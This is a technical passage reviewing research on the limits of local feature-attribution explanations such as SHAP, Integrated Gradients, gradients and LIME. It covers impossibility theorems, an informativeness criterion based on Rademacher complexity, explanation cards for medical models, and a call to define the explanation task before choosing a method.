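A worst-case theorem can hold even if most models are easier, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study curves of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They ask how often the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have different signs. When $n = 2$ and the baseline data have an average of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the slope is $2a - 1$ and the score is $0.4a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

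They say the signs differ 25% to 50% of the time for such curves, but that range doesn't hold for every baseline that meets their stated conditions. With a single baseline of 0.8, which meets them, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

Their experiments used small networks trained on five tabular datasets and convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test cases for each. To get the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. The attributions then had to answer two questions:

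- **Recourse:** does raising the feature raise the output?
- **Spurious features:** does the output respond to this feature more strongly than it does in 80% of comparable cases?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

The recourse results for tabular data are weaker evidence about trained networks than they appear. The test's rule was that a high score means raising the feature raises the output. For a linear model with weight $w_j$, the SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. If values are spread evenly around the average, the rule is no better than guessing, even for a linear model.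 A user could still recover the weight exactly by dividing the score by $x_j - \bar x_j$.

This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since $x_j - x'_j$ is then never negative. The experiment gives users good reason not to read the sign of a score as a direction, but it does not show that the scores contained no information about direction.

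The image results have a different weakness. They concern single pixels, which few people who look at a heat map want to know about. A small change to one pixel also barely affects most classifiers, and Bilodeau and colleagues ran into rounding errors with changes below 1% of the range.

### Querying the model for a defined task

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define their question and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a user can try $n$ random values of it near the input and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the values tried extend a distance $\delta$ from the input, and a change of $\varepsilon$ counts as important. The test then never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

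$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 22 queries give a sensitivity of 90%. For ten watermark pixels that can all change together, about 20,000 queries are enough, by calculation, to detect over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is impractical for a large watermark. The user also has to know $L$, which is hard to bound tightly for a deep network. But a developer who only wants to know whether removing a particular watermark changes the prediction needs just one extra query per image.

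Outsiders could try to check a model's explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received and looking for inconsistencies. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that they may need an enormous number of queries when there are many features.

### When an explanation is informative

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns particular questions about a model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all beyond the prediction. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the user considers possible. Seeing the prediction for an input narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give the same output there. Seeing the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that also have the same explanation. The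 explanation is informative if the second class is strictly less complex than the first, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(z_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(z_n)}{n}\right]$$

The $z_i$ are random inputs, and each label $\sigma_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. This quantity is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory.

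To be informative, an explanation must rule out more than a few models. A decision tree's output is constant except at its boundaries, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out only trees with a boundary exactly at the input, and the remaining trees fit random labels just as well. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is also uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful.

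The table summarises the results for four kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and age under 30", together with its precision. Precision is the share of matching cases that get the same prediction. The counterfactuals here are nearby inputs with a different predicted class.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Linear functions with bounded weights; functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
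| SHAP (marginal) | Trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per feature | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |

The proofs for the gradient start with any function that fits the random labels and change it in a tiny neighbourhood of the input until its gradient there matches the explanation. The change need not affect the function's value at any labelled point, so the function fits the labels as well as before. Even nearly linear functions have this problem if they are allowed to contain tiny, steep wiggles.

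SHAP uses the model's outputs over much more of the input space, but it has a similar gap. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can fit random labels in tiny regions that avoid all such points, leaving the SHAP values unchanged.

The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, because exact SHAP values recover each feature's contribution in additive models like these. But if the function for age can jump anywhere, a user who knows age's contribution at 43 can infer nothing about its contribution at 44. An explainer can therefore score perfectly on a benchmark and still give the user no way to predict the model's behaviour on other cases.

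Explanations that describe a whole region avoid this problem. A 100% precise anchor is informative for trees of any depth. So is the nearest counterfactual, because it guarantees that no closer input has a different class, but practical algorithms usually find a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest. Gradients can also become informative if the provider guarantees *local stability*, a bound on how much the explanation can change within a given distance of the input. This works for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients.

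Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are hard to justify for auditing or high-risk uses unless the developer shows that the model is simple or the explanation stable. The results support asking for that evidence, but they don't show that explanations of real models are worthless. Every trained tree has a finite depth, so its explanation counts as informative to anyone who knows a limit on that depth. But the definition is yes-or-no and doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, which is what matters in practice. A gradient counts as informative under any finite limit on how fast it changes, even if the limit is so loose that the gradient is useful only for tiny changes. Günther and colleagues list measuring the amount of information as future work.

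### How far the theorems reach

One way to make "simple" more precise is to limit curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study methods that are complete and linear and that give a score of zero to any feature the model ignores. For smooth models, they prove that the scores equal

$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $x_0$ is any reference point. If small changes to the model cause only limited changes to the scores, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the model's maximum curvature. For a nearly linear model with few features, the scores therefore do reveal the slopes, provided that the user also knows the baseline. The bound is of little use for a photograph with 50,000 pixels, or for a function with sharp bends like the three ReLU examples.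 Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so some deep networks may be closer to the easy case.

Attributions can be hard to interpret even for a medical model with few features. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study models that predict heart disease, plotting the SHAP value for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. In one plot, patients of almost the same age have SHAP values of opposite sign. In another, the SHAP values rise steadily with age, yet the model's prediction for the patient falls when only age increases. This can happen because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. For an additive model, the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with age.

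The 2026 paper proposes giving users a card that states which conclusions are valid. In its loan example, the model's advice to an applicant is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that this advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs might alter the decision.

The SHAP card shows the largest and smallest effects on the prediction from changing each similar patient's age. If the range is wide, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age. But the range comes from querying the model, so it measures that effect more directly than the SHAP values do.

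The paper also has a test for whether a model is close to additive in a region. Suppose that, among patients with the same value of a feature, the feature's SHAP value has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$, and that this holds for each of $d$ features. Then an additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound still allows a typical error of 0.1, which is large for a predicted probability.

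Amoukou and Brunel, in *Regional Explanations*, find that Shapley values and LIME can fail to detect locally important features even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact, so better estimation would not fix the problem.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. In the earlier example of two training runs that produce $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$, a faithful ranking puts a different feature first for each model, so it is not stable. Declaring a tie makes the ranking stable but incomplete. The proof has been checked in the Lean proof assistant. The theorem limits what one can say across retrained models, but a ranking can still be right about a single model.

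### Defining the task before the method

These papers commonly recommend stating what the user wants to know before choosing an explainer. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues call for the whole field to adopt that order. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study.

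The small percentages are uncertain because the team agreed with 22 of the 25 language model answers it checked, and a 12% error rate could account for a large part of an 11% result. The survey of practitioners gives independent support. Just over half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because it had rigorous research behind it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues don't ask researchers to stop developing methods. They ask each paper to meet five requirements:

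1. Define precisely what the explanation is for and who will use it.
2. Make claims that an experiment could refute.
3. Test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated purpose.
4. Describe a concrete application.
5. Evaluate the explanation in its intended setting, with people where possible.

The proposal would most change how researchers use automatic scores. Researchers now often treat a good deletion or stability score as valuable in itself. They would first have to show that the score predicts success at a particular task. For shortcut detection, they could give one group of developers explanations with high deletion scores and another group explanations with low ones, then measure how often each group finds a planted shortcut. If the scores did not predict the developers' success, a high score would be no reason to choose a method for that task.

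Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy, while explainability has none. This is their reply to the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it. Task performance could supply a measure for explainability, but it cannot replace a test of faithfulness. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation-highlighting tool would pass a task-based test without explaining anything about the model.
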